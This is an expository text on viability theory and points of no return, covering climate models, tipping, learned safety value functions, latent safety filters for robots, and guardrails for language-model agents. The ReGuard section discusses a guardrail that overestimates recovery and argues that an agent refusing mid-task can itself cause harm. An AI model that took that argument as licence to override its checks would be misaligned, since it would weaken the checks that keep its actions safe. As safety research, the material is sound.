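Van Zalinge and colleagues call the climate viable in a given year if the temperature is below the limit with at least a chosen probability. They define the point of no return as the first year in which even the most drastic plan leaves the climate non-viable for more than a tolerated number of years. Their second definition is the first year in which even that plan leaves the climate non-viable in 2100.

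If the tolerated number is zero, the first definition marks entry into the unviable region. The second definition is closer to the unrecoverable region, with a deadline for the return. This second definition does not limit how hot the world gets before 2100 or what happens afterwards.

Van Zalinge and colleagues first tested the definition that allows a tolerated period on a model whose only variable was temperature. On a middling emissions scenario, with a required probability of 90 percent, the last date was 2071 if they tolerated no years above the limit, 2088 if they tolerated 20 and 2116 if they tolerated 50. With 20 years tolerated, raising the required probability from 80 to 99 percent moved the date from 2127 to 2058, a difference of 69 years. At 90 percent, removing the tipping point from the model moved the date by only seven years, from 2088 to 2095. The contrast between these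 effects is partly artificial, because they deliberately made the random variation large so that its effect would be visible.

For PlaSim, Van Zalinge and colleagues used the 2100 definition, a limit of 2 °C and a probability of 90 percent. If people could control the concentration of greenhouse gases directly, the last dates would be around 2050. If people control only emissions, which fall by about 4 percent a year once cuts begin, the dates are 2022, 2026 and 2029 for three different scenarios. These dates are roughly 30 years earlier because CO₂ stays in the air long after it is emitted, so concentrations keep rising for some time after emissions start to fall. They warn against giving much weight to the exact years, since PlaSim is highly simplified.

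### How speed and tolerated risk move the date

Three of the same researchers and the economist Frederick van der Ploeg soon produced more realistic dates. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, built a model with seven variables that reproduces the average and the spread of a large set of international climate models. Emissions in their model follow

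$$E(t)=E_0e^{0.01t}\,(1-a(t))\,(1-m(t))-E_{\text{neg}}(t).$$

Without action, emissions grow by 1 percent a year. The clean share of energy, $m$, starts at 14 percent, and the share of the remaining emissions people capture and store, $a$, starts at zero. From the starting year on, both rise by the same number of percentage points each year. $E_{\text{neg}}$ is the CO₂ people remove from the air, which is zero in the table below.

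The table gives the first starting year that is too late to have warming below the limit in 2100 with the stated probability.

| Yearly rise in both shares | 1.5 °C, 67% | 1.5 °C, 95% | 2 °C, 67% | 2 °C, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2018 | already too late in 2015 | 2035 | 2022 |
| 5 points | 2027 | 2016 | 2045 | 2032 |
| All emissions stop at once | 2034 | 2022 | 2051 | 2038 |

Two percentage points a year is far faster than the clean share grew between 2005 and 2015, when it rose by less than half a point in total. Emissions reach zero after 43 years at two points a year, and after 17 years at five.

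Choices account for most of the differences in the table. Accepting 2 °C instead of 1.5 °C adds 16 to 18 years, accepting a one-in-three risk instead of a one-in-twenty risk adds 11 to 13, and going from two percentage points a year to five adds 9 or 10. Large-scale removal of CO₂ late in the century would move the 2035 date to 2042. Small changes to the model's physical parameters mostly moved the dates by four years or less, though a change in the strength of the greenhouse effect moved them by up to eight.

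Aengenheyster and colleagues think their dates may be a little optimistic, partly because the model allows warming to exceed the limit temporarily before 2100. They also concede that the choice of 2100 is arbitrary and ignores later warming, a common problem with fixed end dates.

### The dates as they look in 2026

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the world by 1.37 °C in 2025 and was adding 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, warming reaches 1.5 °C around 2030. For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the start of 2026, which is about three years of emissions at the current 42 billion tonnes a year. If net emissions instead fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero in about six years to stay within that budget, and each year of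 delay would shorten the time available for the decline by two years.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that a temporary breach of 1.5 °C is now "inevitable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Even the lowest path that UNEP considers possible peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C. UNEP considers only cuts that it thinks countries could make, so its conclusion is consistent with the table, where an immediate stop could still work until 2034, and with the budget of Forster and colleagues, which is still above zero. The world may still be inside the kernel for 1.5 °C if the permitted actions include ending all emissions tomorrow, but it is outside if they include only what UNEP thinks possible. The required probability also matters, since Forster and colleagues find that the budgets for low limits turn negative when it is high and more of the uncertainties are included.

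UNEP's lowest path has about a 50 percent chance of returning warming to 1.5 °C by 2100, according to its summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That path would require cutting emissions by 45 percent from 2025 levels by 2035, but countries' pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent. So on UNEP's view of what is possible, the world is in the unviable region for 1.5 °C but not yet in the unrecoverable one.

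That second boundary is harder to locate. According to an earlier UNEP report described in Free Press Journal's *World Set To Breach 1.5°C Warming Limit But Route Back Remains Open*, removing CO₂ can bring temperatures back below 1.5 °C only if the peak stays well below 2 °C. Forster and colleagues describe a physical uncertainty in budget calculations, which assume that removing a tonne of CO₂ cools the world about as much as emitting a tonne warmed it. This probably holds for a small excess, but in some models it holds less well for a large one.

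According to the 2018 calculation, there is still time to begin action that would give a 67 percent probability of keeping warming within 2 °C. The calculation assumed that emissions would grow by 1 percent a year until action began. Emissions of all greenhouse gases have grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief, which is close to that assumed rate. Every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

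### A finer map of safe and unsafe states

People might impose constraints other than a temperature limit. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed a set of "planetary boundaries", physical and biological limits within which they expected human development to remain safe. The boundary for climate is a CO₂ concentration of 350 parts per million, with a zone of uncertainty up to 450. The concentration in 2025 was 425.6, so if the limit is 350, the world is already outside the acceptable set and the only question left is whether and how it can return. The concentration has risen by 2.6 a year since 2019, and at that pace it will pass 450 in about nine years. In 2017 Mathias, Anderies and Janssen used viability theory to show how quickly the capacity to comply with the climate boundaries is shrinking.

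Heitzig and colleagues divided states in more detail in 2016, and Kittel and colleagues later restated that division in terms of viability theory. It distinguishes the default course, where nobody intervenes, from management, where people steer. The boat from the first section shows the main regions if resting is the default. In the last column, a crew carries fallen boats back up to position 4.

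| Region | What is possible there | Boat without a crew | Boat with a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | staying acceptable forever with no management | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Manageable region | staying acceptable forever with some policy | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Backwater | staying acceptable with management, but never reaching a shelter | 3 | none |
| Lake | staying acceptable with management, or reaching a shelter by way of failure | none | 3 |
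| Abyss | being acceptable for a limited time only | 1, 2 | none |
| Trench | never being acceptable again | 0 | none |

The manageable region is the viability kernel. The shelter is the part of the kernel where nothing goes wrong even without intervention, but the kernel alone doesn't distinguish it from the rest. The unrecoverable region consists of trenches, abysses and "eddies", where the system relapses endlessly.

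The rower at 3 can either row forever or fall once and then rest. Kittel and colleagues call this choice the lake dilemma. (These lakes have nothing to do with phosphorus.) The rower can put off the choice indefinitely in some lakes, but in others one of the two options disappears after a deadline.

### A model of carbon, output and renewable knowledge

Kittel and colleagues applied this map to a model of the world with three variables. $A$ is the carbon in the air above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes, $Y$ is yearly economic output, and $S$ is accumulated knowledge of how to produce renewable energy:

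$$\frac{dA}{dt}=E-\frac{A}{50},\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=(\beta-\theta A)\,Y,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=R-\frac{S}{50}.$$

Emissions $E$ come from fossil energy, and $R$ is the renewable energy produced. Output grows at a basic rate $\beta$ of 3 percent, but climate damage reduces this growth and cancels it entirely when $A$ reaches 350. Energy use rises with output. As people learn more about renewables, these become cheaper and supply a larger share of energy.

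A state is acceptable if $A$ is at most 345, which corresponds to 450 parts per million, and output is at least $40 trillion, about its level in 2000. The minimum for output follows Kate Raworth's argument that people need a social minimum as well as environmental limits. Managers can halve the basic growth rate, or use taxes and subsidies to halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels.

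Without intervention, the model ends up in one of two states. In one, renewables take over, carbon falls back to its old level and output grows without limit. In the other, the economy runs on fossil fuels alone and stagnates at $48 trillion, with carbon at 350, just outside the acceptable set. The shelter consists of states where renewables are already cheap enough to take over without intervention.

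Kittel and colleagues put the world of about 2015 at $A=240$, with output of $70 trillion and little renewable knowledge. This state is in a lake with a deadline. Managers could stay within both limits forever by holding growth down, but the world would remain a fossil economy that doesn't grow and needs constant management. Or they could reach the shelter by pushing renewables, but they would exceed the carbon limit on the way, even if they also held growth down. The model's economy emits about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year and nature absorbs 4.8 billion, so at that pace the 105 billion tonnes left before the carbon limit would be used up in about 20 years.

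The option of staying within the limits depends on small differences in the basic growth rate $\beta$ and the carbon limit. A stagnant fossil economy settles at $A=\beta/\theta$, where climate damage cancels basic growth. To keep $A$ at or below 345, managers must be able to bring $\beta$ below about 2.96 percent, just under the default of 3. If $\beta$ stays below about 2.5 percent, output eventually falls under $40 trillion. If managers can't get $\beta$ below 2.96 percent, the backwater disappears and only eddies remain. With a carbon limit of 351 instead of 345, the stagnant fossil economy would be acceptable without management. Kittel and colleagues describe the model as minimal, so it is weak evidence about the real world, but it shows that a lake dilemma can arise from ordinary assumptions about growth and energy.

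### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A threshold is usually the level of outside pressure at which a system would collapse if the pressure stayed there. Systems take time to respond, so a brief excess may do no lasting harm. Paul Ritchie and colleagues argued in 2021 that a part of the climate system can survive an excess that is brief compared with the time that part takes to change. An ice sheet that melts over centuries allows more time than a monsoon that can shift within years. For small excesses near a typical threshold, doubling the time above it cuts the largest safe excess to about a quarter.

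The irreversible phosphorus lake behaves the same way. It collapses if inputs stay above 0.23. Suppose the lake has settled with inputs at 0.15. Inputs then rise to 0.3 at the farmers' maximum rate of 0.1 a year, stay there for three years and fall back at the same rate. They are above the threshold for about four and a half years. Phosphorus climbs to about 0.75, well over the ceiling of 0.5, and then the lake clears. If inputs stay at 0.3 for four years instead of three, the lake collapses permanently.

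A rule against inputs above 0.23 would thus forbid some paths that end well. The lake still has a boundary it must not cross, but that boundary depends on both the inputs and the amount of phosphorus in the lake. For an agent, a limit on the pressure on a system is a cautious substitute for such a boundary, useful when nobody can measure how far the system has already moved.

Even a survivable overshoot is harmful. According to UNEP's summary, every further fraction of a degree and every further year of overshoot raises the risk of irreversible change in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean currents and corals. Hellmann and colleagues give a starker example from a simple model of the carbon cycle. On some of its paths, the land loses nearly all its carbon, turns to desert and later becomes green again. They count those paths as failures because civilisation would have collapsed during the desert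 phase, a loss the model does not represent.

### Changing too fast

A fixed threshold can look too strict because some overshoots are safe. It can also be too lenient, because a system may tip when conditions change too fast for it to keep up, even if they never reach a dangerous level. Peter Ashwin, Sebastian Wieczorek and colleagues have worked out the mathematics of such cases, which they call rate-induced tipping.

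A steel ball on a table, dragged along by a magnet underneath, shows how it works. Wherever the magnet stops, the ball has a stable resting place above it, so no position of the magnet is dangerous. If the magnet moves at speed $r$ and the ball lags behind by a distance $z$, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=r-p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the speed at which the magnet pulls the ball along. The pull grows with the lag at first, then weakens as the ball gets too far away. Suppose its maximum is 10 centimetres per second. At 9 centimetres per second, the ball follows at a steady distance. At 11, the lag grows by at least a centimetre every second until friction holds the ball where it is.

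Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues found the same effect in a model of peat. Microbes in the soil give off heat as they break down the peat, and they do this faster when the soil is warmer. If the air warms slowly, the heat escapes and the soil stays close to air temperature. If the air warms by the same amount but faster than a critical rate, the soil heats itself uncontrollably.

In such a system, a ban on temperatures above a certain level can fail even if everyone obeys it. For the magnet, the limit is a maximum lag, and a safety filter that monitored only the magnet's position would never detect the danger. One could fix the definition by adding the lag to the state, as Martin did with the farmers' inputs. But peat, ice sheets, forests and ocean currents each respond at a different rate, so each would need at least one variable of its own, and every added variable multiplies the size of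 the grid.

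## Robots and language-model agents that learn where the boundary lies

The lake and climate models had equations, so researchers could calculate which states lead to failure. Nobody has equations for which combinations of grip, speed and tilt make a spill unavoidable when a robot lifts an open bag of sweets. But a spill is easy to recognize once it has happened, so engineers have a computer learn the boundary from examples of different actions and their outcomes.

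### The safety value function

Repeated deletion only sorts states into viable and unviable, but a learning algorithm works better with a number that it can improve gradually. People first choose a margin function $h(x)$, which is negative in the failure set and zero or more elsewhere. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value function $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it starts at $x$ and follows the best policy:

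$$V(x)=\max_{\text{policies}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\,h(x_t).$$

The viability kernel is the set of states $x$ where $V(x)\ge 0$, because from those states some policy keeps the margin from ever turning negative. From any other state, the margin turns negative at some point under every policy.

The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one still to come, so

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

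For the boat above the waterfall, the margin is the boat's position minus 1. We can solve this equation by starting with $V=h$ and applying its right-hand side repeatedly.

| Position | Margin $h$ | $V$ after one round | $V$ after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Further rounds change nothing. $V$ turns negative at positions 1 and 2 in the same order that repeated deletion removed them. At position 2, the margin is still positive because the boat is afloat, but $V$ is negative because the boat can no longer be saved.

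The starting point matters, since a value of −1 at every position also satisfies the equation. Learning algorithms avoid this ambiguity with a discounted version, which has only one solution:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,h(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\},\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

But discounting can move the boundary. With $\gamma=0.9$, position 2 has a value of −0.71 and still counts as doomed. With $\gamma=0.5$, its value is 0.25, so it counts as safe even though the boat will go over the fall in two steps.

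A safety filter can use $V$ to check each proposed action. It allows the action if the resulting state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action that leads to the highest value. The same filter works for any agent, because $V$ depends on the failure set and the possible actions but not on the agent's task. Control engineers call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the equation that $V$ satisfies in continuous time.

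### When a penalty is as good as a ban

A designer could instead penalize failure. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and designers often subtract reward when it fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a penalty produces the same behaviour as a ban.

Suppose that a reward $t$ seconds away counts for $e^{-t/\tau}$ of its full value, so that $\tau$ measures how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose also that failure follows within $T_f$ seconds from every unviable state. The agent can then put off a penalty $p$ only so long, and the penalty still counts for at least $p\,e^{-T_f/\tau}$ when the agent leaves the kernel. If $R$ is the highest reward per second in the unviable states, and $W$ is the lowest total reward that the best safe policy earns from any viable state, it is enough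 that $p$ exceeds

$$p^*=(R\tau-W)\,e^{T_f/\tau}-R\tau.$$

When the penalty is above this threshold, every optimal policy keeps an agent that starts in the kernel inside it, and collects as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further makes no difference, because the agent never incurs it.

The exponential term makes slow failures hard to deter. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses a point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, but gains a point per second while falling off the edge. With $\tau=1$, the required penalty is about 4.4 if the fall takes one second, 295 if it takes five and 43,900 if it takes ten. An agent with a short horizon would need an enormous penalty to avoid a harm that arrives decades after the point of no return. A longer horizon lowers the required penalty at first. But because this robot loses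 points on the shelf, a very long horizon gives more weight to the losses it could avoid by falling, and the required penalty rises again.

Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest unviable state that people can recognise. For the boat, that means a penalty at position 2 instead of at the waterfall. But someone must already know that a boat at position 2 can no longer avoid the waterfall, and the penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

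The required penalty also depends on how the reward function defines success. In a simulated satellite, any penalty above zero was enough when the only reward was for reaching the target state. When the satellite earned one point for being near the right height at any speed, the required penalty was 111. When the reward function subtracted points for fast movement and fuel use, the required penalty was 136.

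The proof assumes a limit on the time to failure, which many smooth models lack. For example, a pencil can take arbitrarily long to fall if it starts close enough to upright. The proof also assumes that the agent can avoid failure with certainty. The first section showed that this is often impossible when chance is involved, so people have to set a tolerance for risk. Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty cannot reliably express such a tolerance. In their example, an agent can either wait or take an action that earns a point and leads to failure, and the tolerance lets it choose failure 10 percent of the time. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, any mixture of the two actions is optimal.

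A large enough penalty for catastrophe is equivalent to a ban only if some policy carries no risk. If every policy carries some risk, an extremely large penalty makes the agent reduce that risk at the expense of everything else, while a smaller one may let it accept more risk in exchange for reward. A limit on the probability of catastrophe specifies directly how much risk is acceptable. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works when a neural network only approximates the total reward.

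### Room for error

An agent that moves right along a boundary is exposed even if the boundary is correct. Heim and colleagues propose that the agent learn their count of safe actions, described in the first section, by trial. Their algorithm estimates how many safe actions will remain after each possible action and how uncertain that estimate is, then tries the most uncertain action among those that are probably safe. This greatly reduced failures during learning but could not guarantee safety until the estimates had settled. Heim and colleagues recommend the algorithm for systems where failures are "costly but not critical", which excludes cases where one mistake is fatal.

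The count also covers only the next action. A state can have three safe actions that all lead to a state with only one. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that entropy regularisation, a common training technique, takes later steps into account. It gives the agent a bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. If the agent must stay in the kernel, the bonus at a state with $n$ safe actions is at most proportional to $\ln n$. For the boat, $\ln n$ is 1.1 at positions 4 and 5, and zero at position 3. Because the bonus accumulates over time, the agent tends to avoid states that lead to ones with few safe actions.

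In one test, the agent had to keep a pendulum as close as possible to 40 degrees from upright, where its motor was too weak to hold it. Tilting beyond 90 degrees counted as failure. Agents with a larger bonus kept the pendulum more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances, although they had trained without any. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but its gait was slower, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

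An agent trained with the bonus gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty reproduces the ban exactly. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level, and above a finite threshold the most likely action is always safe. An agent that always takes its most likely action can then stay in the kernel, but one that samples from the probabilities will eventually leave it. A larger bonus requires a larger penalty.

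### Robots that work from camera images

For the boat, the state is one number. A robot's camera image contains tens of thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to safety. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a neural network to find a more compact state. Its world model has an encoder, which turns images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a second part that predicts the next latent state after each action. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on those labels supplies the margin function. The computer then learns $V$ entirely from paths the world model predicts, so this step causes no further real-world accidents.

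A simulated car steering around a round obstacle has a true state of only three variables, so the filter's errors could be measured exactly. The filter trained on images classified 0.3 percent of states as safe when a collision was unavoidable, and 2.1 percent as unsafe when the car could still avoid the obstacle. Its policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where that was possible, compared with 246 for a filter that learned from the true state.

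In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks, but knocking one over counted as failure. In one failed run, $V$ turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the toppled blocks at step 28. The table shows the results of 50 runs with each method. SQRL is a rival method that estimates each action's risk of failure and rejects those above a chosen threshold.

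| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for knocking blocks over | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Filter based on $V$ | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The policy with the penalty still knocked over a block in more than a third of runs, even though the team had tuned its reward. The theorem about finite penalties gives no guarantee for a policy that a neural network has learned imperfectly.

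The third task used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, and the failure was a spill. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a policy that had wrongly learned to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

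This filter does nothing until the last moment, then takes full control. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned values to correct actions more smoothly.

Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and $V$ can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would show only that the robot avoids failure "in its representation of the world". The world model also has to learn from failures, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict. Researchers can spill sweets 150 times in a laboratory to collect examples, but any training data for a catastrophe that can happen only once would have to come from simulations or milder accidents.

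### When refusing to act causes the harm

Language models can now act as agents that make purchases, use software and control machines. Most of their safety mechanisms, or guardrails, block text they classify as harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach classifies the words instead of their consequences, and that blocking an action can itself do harm. For example, an agent driving a car towards an obstacle at speed will crash if it refuses to steer.

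Refusing to act is still an action, and it is safe only if the next state is in the kernel. In the boat example, position 3 is in the kernel, but resting there takes the boat to position 2, which is not. An agent that refuses and then does nothing more is safe only in a shelter, the climate section's term for states where the system stays acceptable without intervention. A chatbot that declines to write a threatening letter usually leaves its user in a shelter, but an agent that stops halfway through moving money between accounts may not.

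*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to a language model's internal states, with harmful text as the failure set. In practice, the method calculates whether the text will turn harmful if the model continues without intervention. It therefore marks the states outside the shelter, some of which may still be in the kernel.

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a guardrail that learns $V$ and a recovery policy together. ReGuard is a small language model (one billion parameters) that reads a text description of the situation. In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the agent chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road counts as failure, and the margin is the distance to the nearest hazard. In the following comparison, each system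 drove by itself.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on a language model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The untrained models are older, and GPT-5 ran with little time to reason, so the comparison with them is weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison with the other small model is more informative because both started from similar models, but ReGuard learned from what eventually happened to the car.

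The team then used the guardrails as filters for other agents. One baseline was a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier, retrained to recognise actions that lead to a crash at the next step. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation stopped whenever it refused an action, but a moving car can't stop instantly. It did not help the agents reach the goal more often. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped either, because the classifier flagged actions only when the crash was one step away. A rule that forbids only the waterfall has the same flaw, because it allows the boat to drift to position 1.

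The boundary in the shopping task is simple enough to work out by hand. An agent must bring a cart under a budget of $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. With $k$ removals left, the cart is viable only if it would be under budget without its $k$ most expensive items. Suppose an agent has two removals left and a cart with items at $40, $35, $20 and $5. Removing the $5 item lowers the total from $100 to $95 but leaves only one removal. The lowest total the agent can then reach is $55, by removing the $40 item, so the first removal made the cart unviable.

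In a recorded run, one of the baseline models made this kind of mistake. ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained version of the same small model met it from five. GPT-4o also met it from seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to draw fine distinctions, but the result suggests that capable models can sometimes find such boundaries unaided.

In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. When it stepped in only as needed, the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. ReGuard had been told the correct way to steer, so the task tested only whether it could persuade the driver. Whether a car in a given place can still avoid failure can therefore depend on how the driver responds to advice,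 so a complete description of the state has to include that response.

These experiments show that refusal can be harmful, but the driving task makes that result more likely because the car has no brakes. In many office tasks, an agent can pause and ask a person. A faulty guardrail can also do more damage if it can override actions, since it can replace a harmless action with a dangerous one. The choice between refusing and overriding depends on whether waiting is safe in the present state, so the guardrail must estimate that too.

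ReGuard errs mostly by being too permissive. It rejected only 1 percent of the actions from which the best recovery policy could still save the car, but it allowed 44 percent of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. They give no formal guarantee, though they note that tests on a finished guardrail could supply a statistical one. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably identifies harm, which many of the tasks people give to agents lack.

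### Constraints in words

A filter trained to prevent spills does not prevent burns, and ordinarily $V$ must be learned again for each new failure set. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure with an image while the robot is running. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) replaces the image with a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The latent state combines the sentence with the camera images, so the same scene can have a different value under a different instruction.

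They tested one such filter on simulated robot arms. In two tasks, the arm moved a block or wiped a table while avoiding named objects. In the others, it stacked blocks in a given order. The underlying controller ignored the instruction. Each figure comes from 50 scenes.

| Task | Followed the instruction: no filter | With filter | Task success: no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 24% | 54% | 100% | 40% |
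| Wiping a table | 16% | 28% | 62% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | 0% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
| Stacking four blocks | 0% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

The filter made the arm comply better with its restrictions in every task, but the arm still hit a forbidden object in 46 percent of runs when moving a block and 72 percent when wiping. The filter also stopped most of the wiping. Poor vision explains only some of these collisions, because when the filter received the exact positions of the objects, the collision rate was still 46 percent when moving a block and 48 percent when wiping.

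The filter did distinguish between forbidden objects and others. In separate tests of the block-moving task, the controller steered the arm towards one of two objects. The arm hit that object in 26 percent of runs when the instruction named it as forbidden, and in 74 percent when the instruction did not mention it. With objects that were not in the training data, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so most of the difference disappeared.

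The margin function is also hard to obtain. Tabbara and colleagues took it from the simulator, where every distance is available, because they found that no available model could reliably recognise failures from images. They showed eleven vision-language models 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4 percent of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6 percent but also wrongly flagged 64.4 percent of the safe images. Two models labelled every image safe. A filter trained on such labels would start with the wrong failure set, and calculating $V$ accurately would not correct it.

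### Dangers that the learned state leaves out

In the first section, a model that recorded only the boat's position missed the drowned passenger. A neural network can make the same mistake without anyone noticing, because nobody chose its variables. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when its filter had learned from both ordinary and infrared images, but failed in 85 percent of them when the filter had learned from ordinary images alone.

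A routine accuracy check could have missed the problem. A classifier that used the ordinary images was right about whether the wax was overheating 87 percent of the time, but mainly because most images showed safe wax. By a measure that accounts for this imbalance, the ordinary images removed only 22 percent of the uncertainty about overheating, while infrared removed 80 percent.

In another experiment, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. The world model trained on camera images gave a low probability of a spill to more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor added, it made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues reduced both the wax and rice problems even for robots that had only a camera during operation. For the wax, they included infrared data in training, and for the rice,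 they made the filter more cautious to allow for poor predictions. Both remedies made the robot refuse more safe actions.

Some errors are unavoidable, however well the filter is trained. If a safe state and a dangerous one have the same latent description, the encoder has discarded the difference between them, so the filter must treat them alike and either miss the danger or refuse the safe action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse for a given latent state at a fixed rate of misses.

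### Unfamiliar situations

Nakamura and colleagues also tested their Skittles filter in conditions that were not in its training data. It still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two of the three kinds of M&M bag, which are stiffer. With one of these two, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The team suspects that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the training bags, and that the world model then wrongly predicted that they would move in the same way.

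Wrong predictions can make a dangerous action look safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. When they used the model to predict a path into that area, the car in the prediction jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

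Their remedy is to treat high uncertainty as a failure. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty, $u$. They add states where $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ to the failure set, then learn $V$ for the enlarged set. The filter then steers the robot away from known failures and situations that the model can't predict.

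Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ from recordings of familiar situations, so that at least a chosen share of familiar movements falls below it. This guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed dangers, because no recordings of the unknown dangers exist. If all the networks make the same confident mistake, their disagreement is small and the filter allows the action.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter's caution during operation. The method compares each predicted latent state with the one the next observation produces, and assumes larger errors after the model has predicted badly. This helps when a bag turns out stiffer than expected, provided the robot detects the difference while it can still put the bag down. The correction comes too late if the model's first visible error is the one that takes the system past the point of no return.

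## A learner that cannot afford one mistake

Suppose an agent faces two closed doors. One leads to a room where it can work safely for years and the other to a shaft that will destroy it, but nothing about the doors shows which is which. The unviable region is small and clearly defined, but the agent can find it only by falling into it. The robots in the previous section learned their boundaries from staged or simulated failures, which this agent doesn't have.

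*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the problem precise with two environments. In the first, action $a$ earns a point at every step, while action $b$ leads to a state where the agent never earns anything again. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. No algorithm does well in both, however much computing power it has, because it must choose its first action before it has any evidence about which environment it is in.

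An agent that keeps guessing at such choices is unlikely to survive for long. If it faces ten unfamiliar situations, and one of the two options in each is fatal, it survives with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

### Why most guarantees of learning assume repairable mistakes

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. A learner succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, losing one point each time, has an average regret of 0.001 per step. That is good enough for recommending films, but not if any of those mistakes could take the agent into the shaft.

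Kosoy calls a state a trap if entering it makes total regret grow in proportion to time, however well the agent acts afterwards. Whether a state is a trap depends on the rewards. If the boat above the waterfall earned points only at positions 4 and 5, position 3 would be a trap, although the boat can stay afloat there forever. If the boat instead earned one point for every step in an acceptable state and nothing elsewhere, the traps would be exactly the states in the unrecoverable region.

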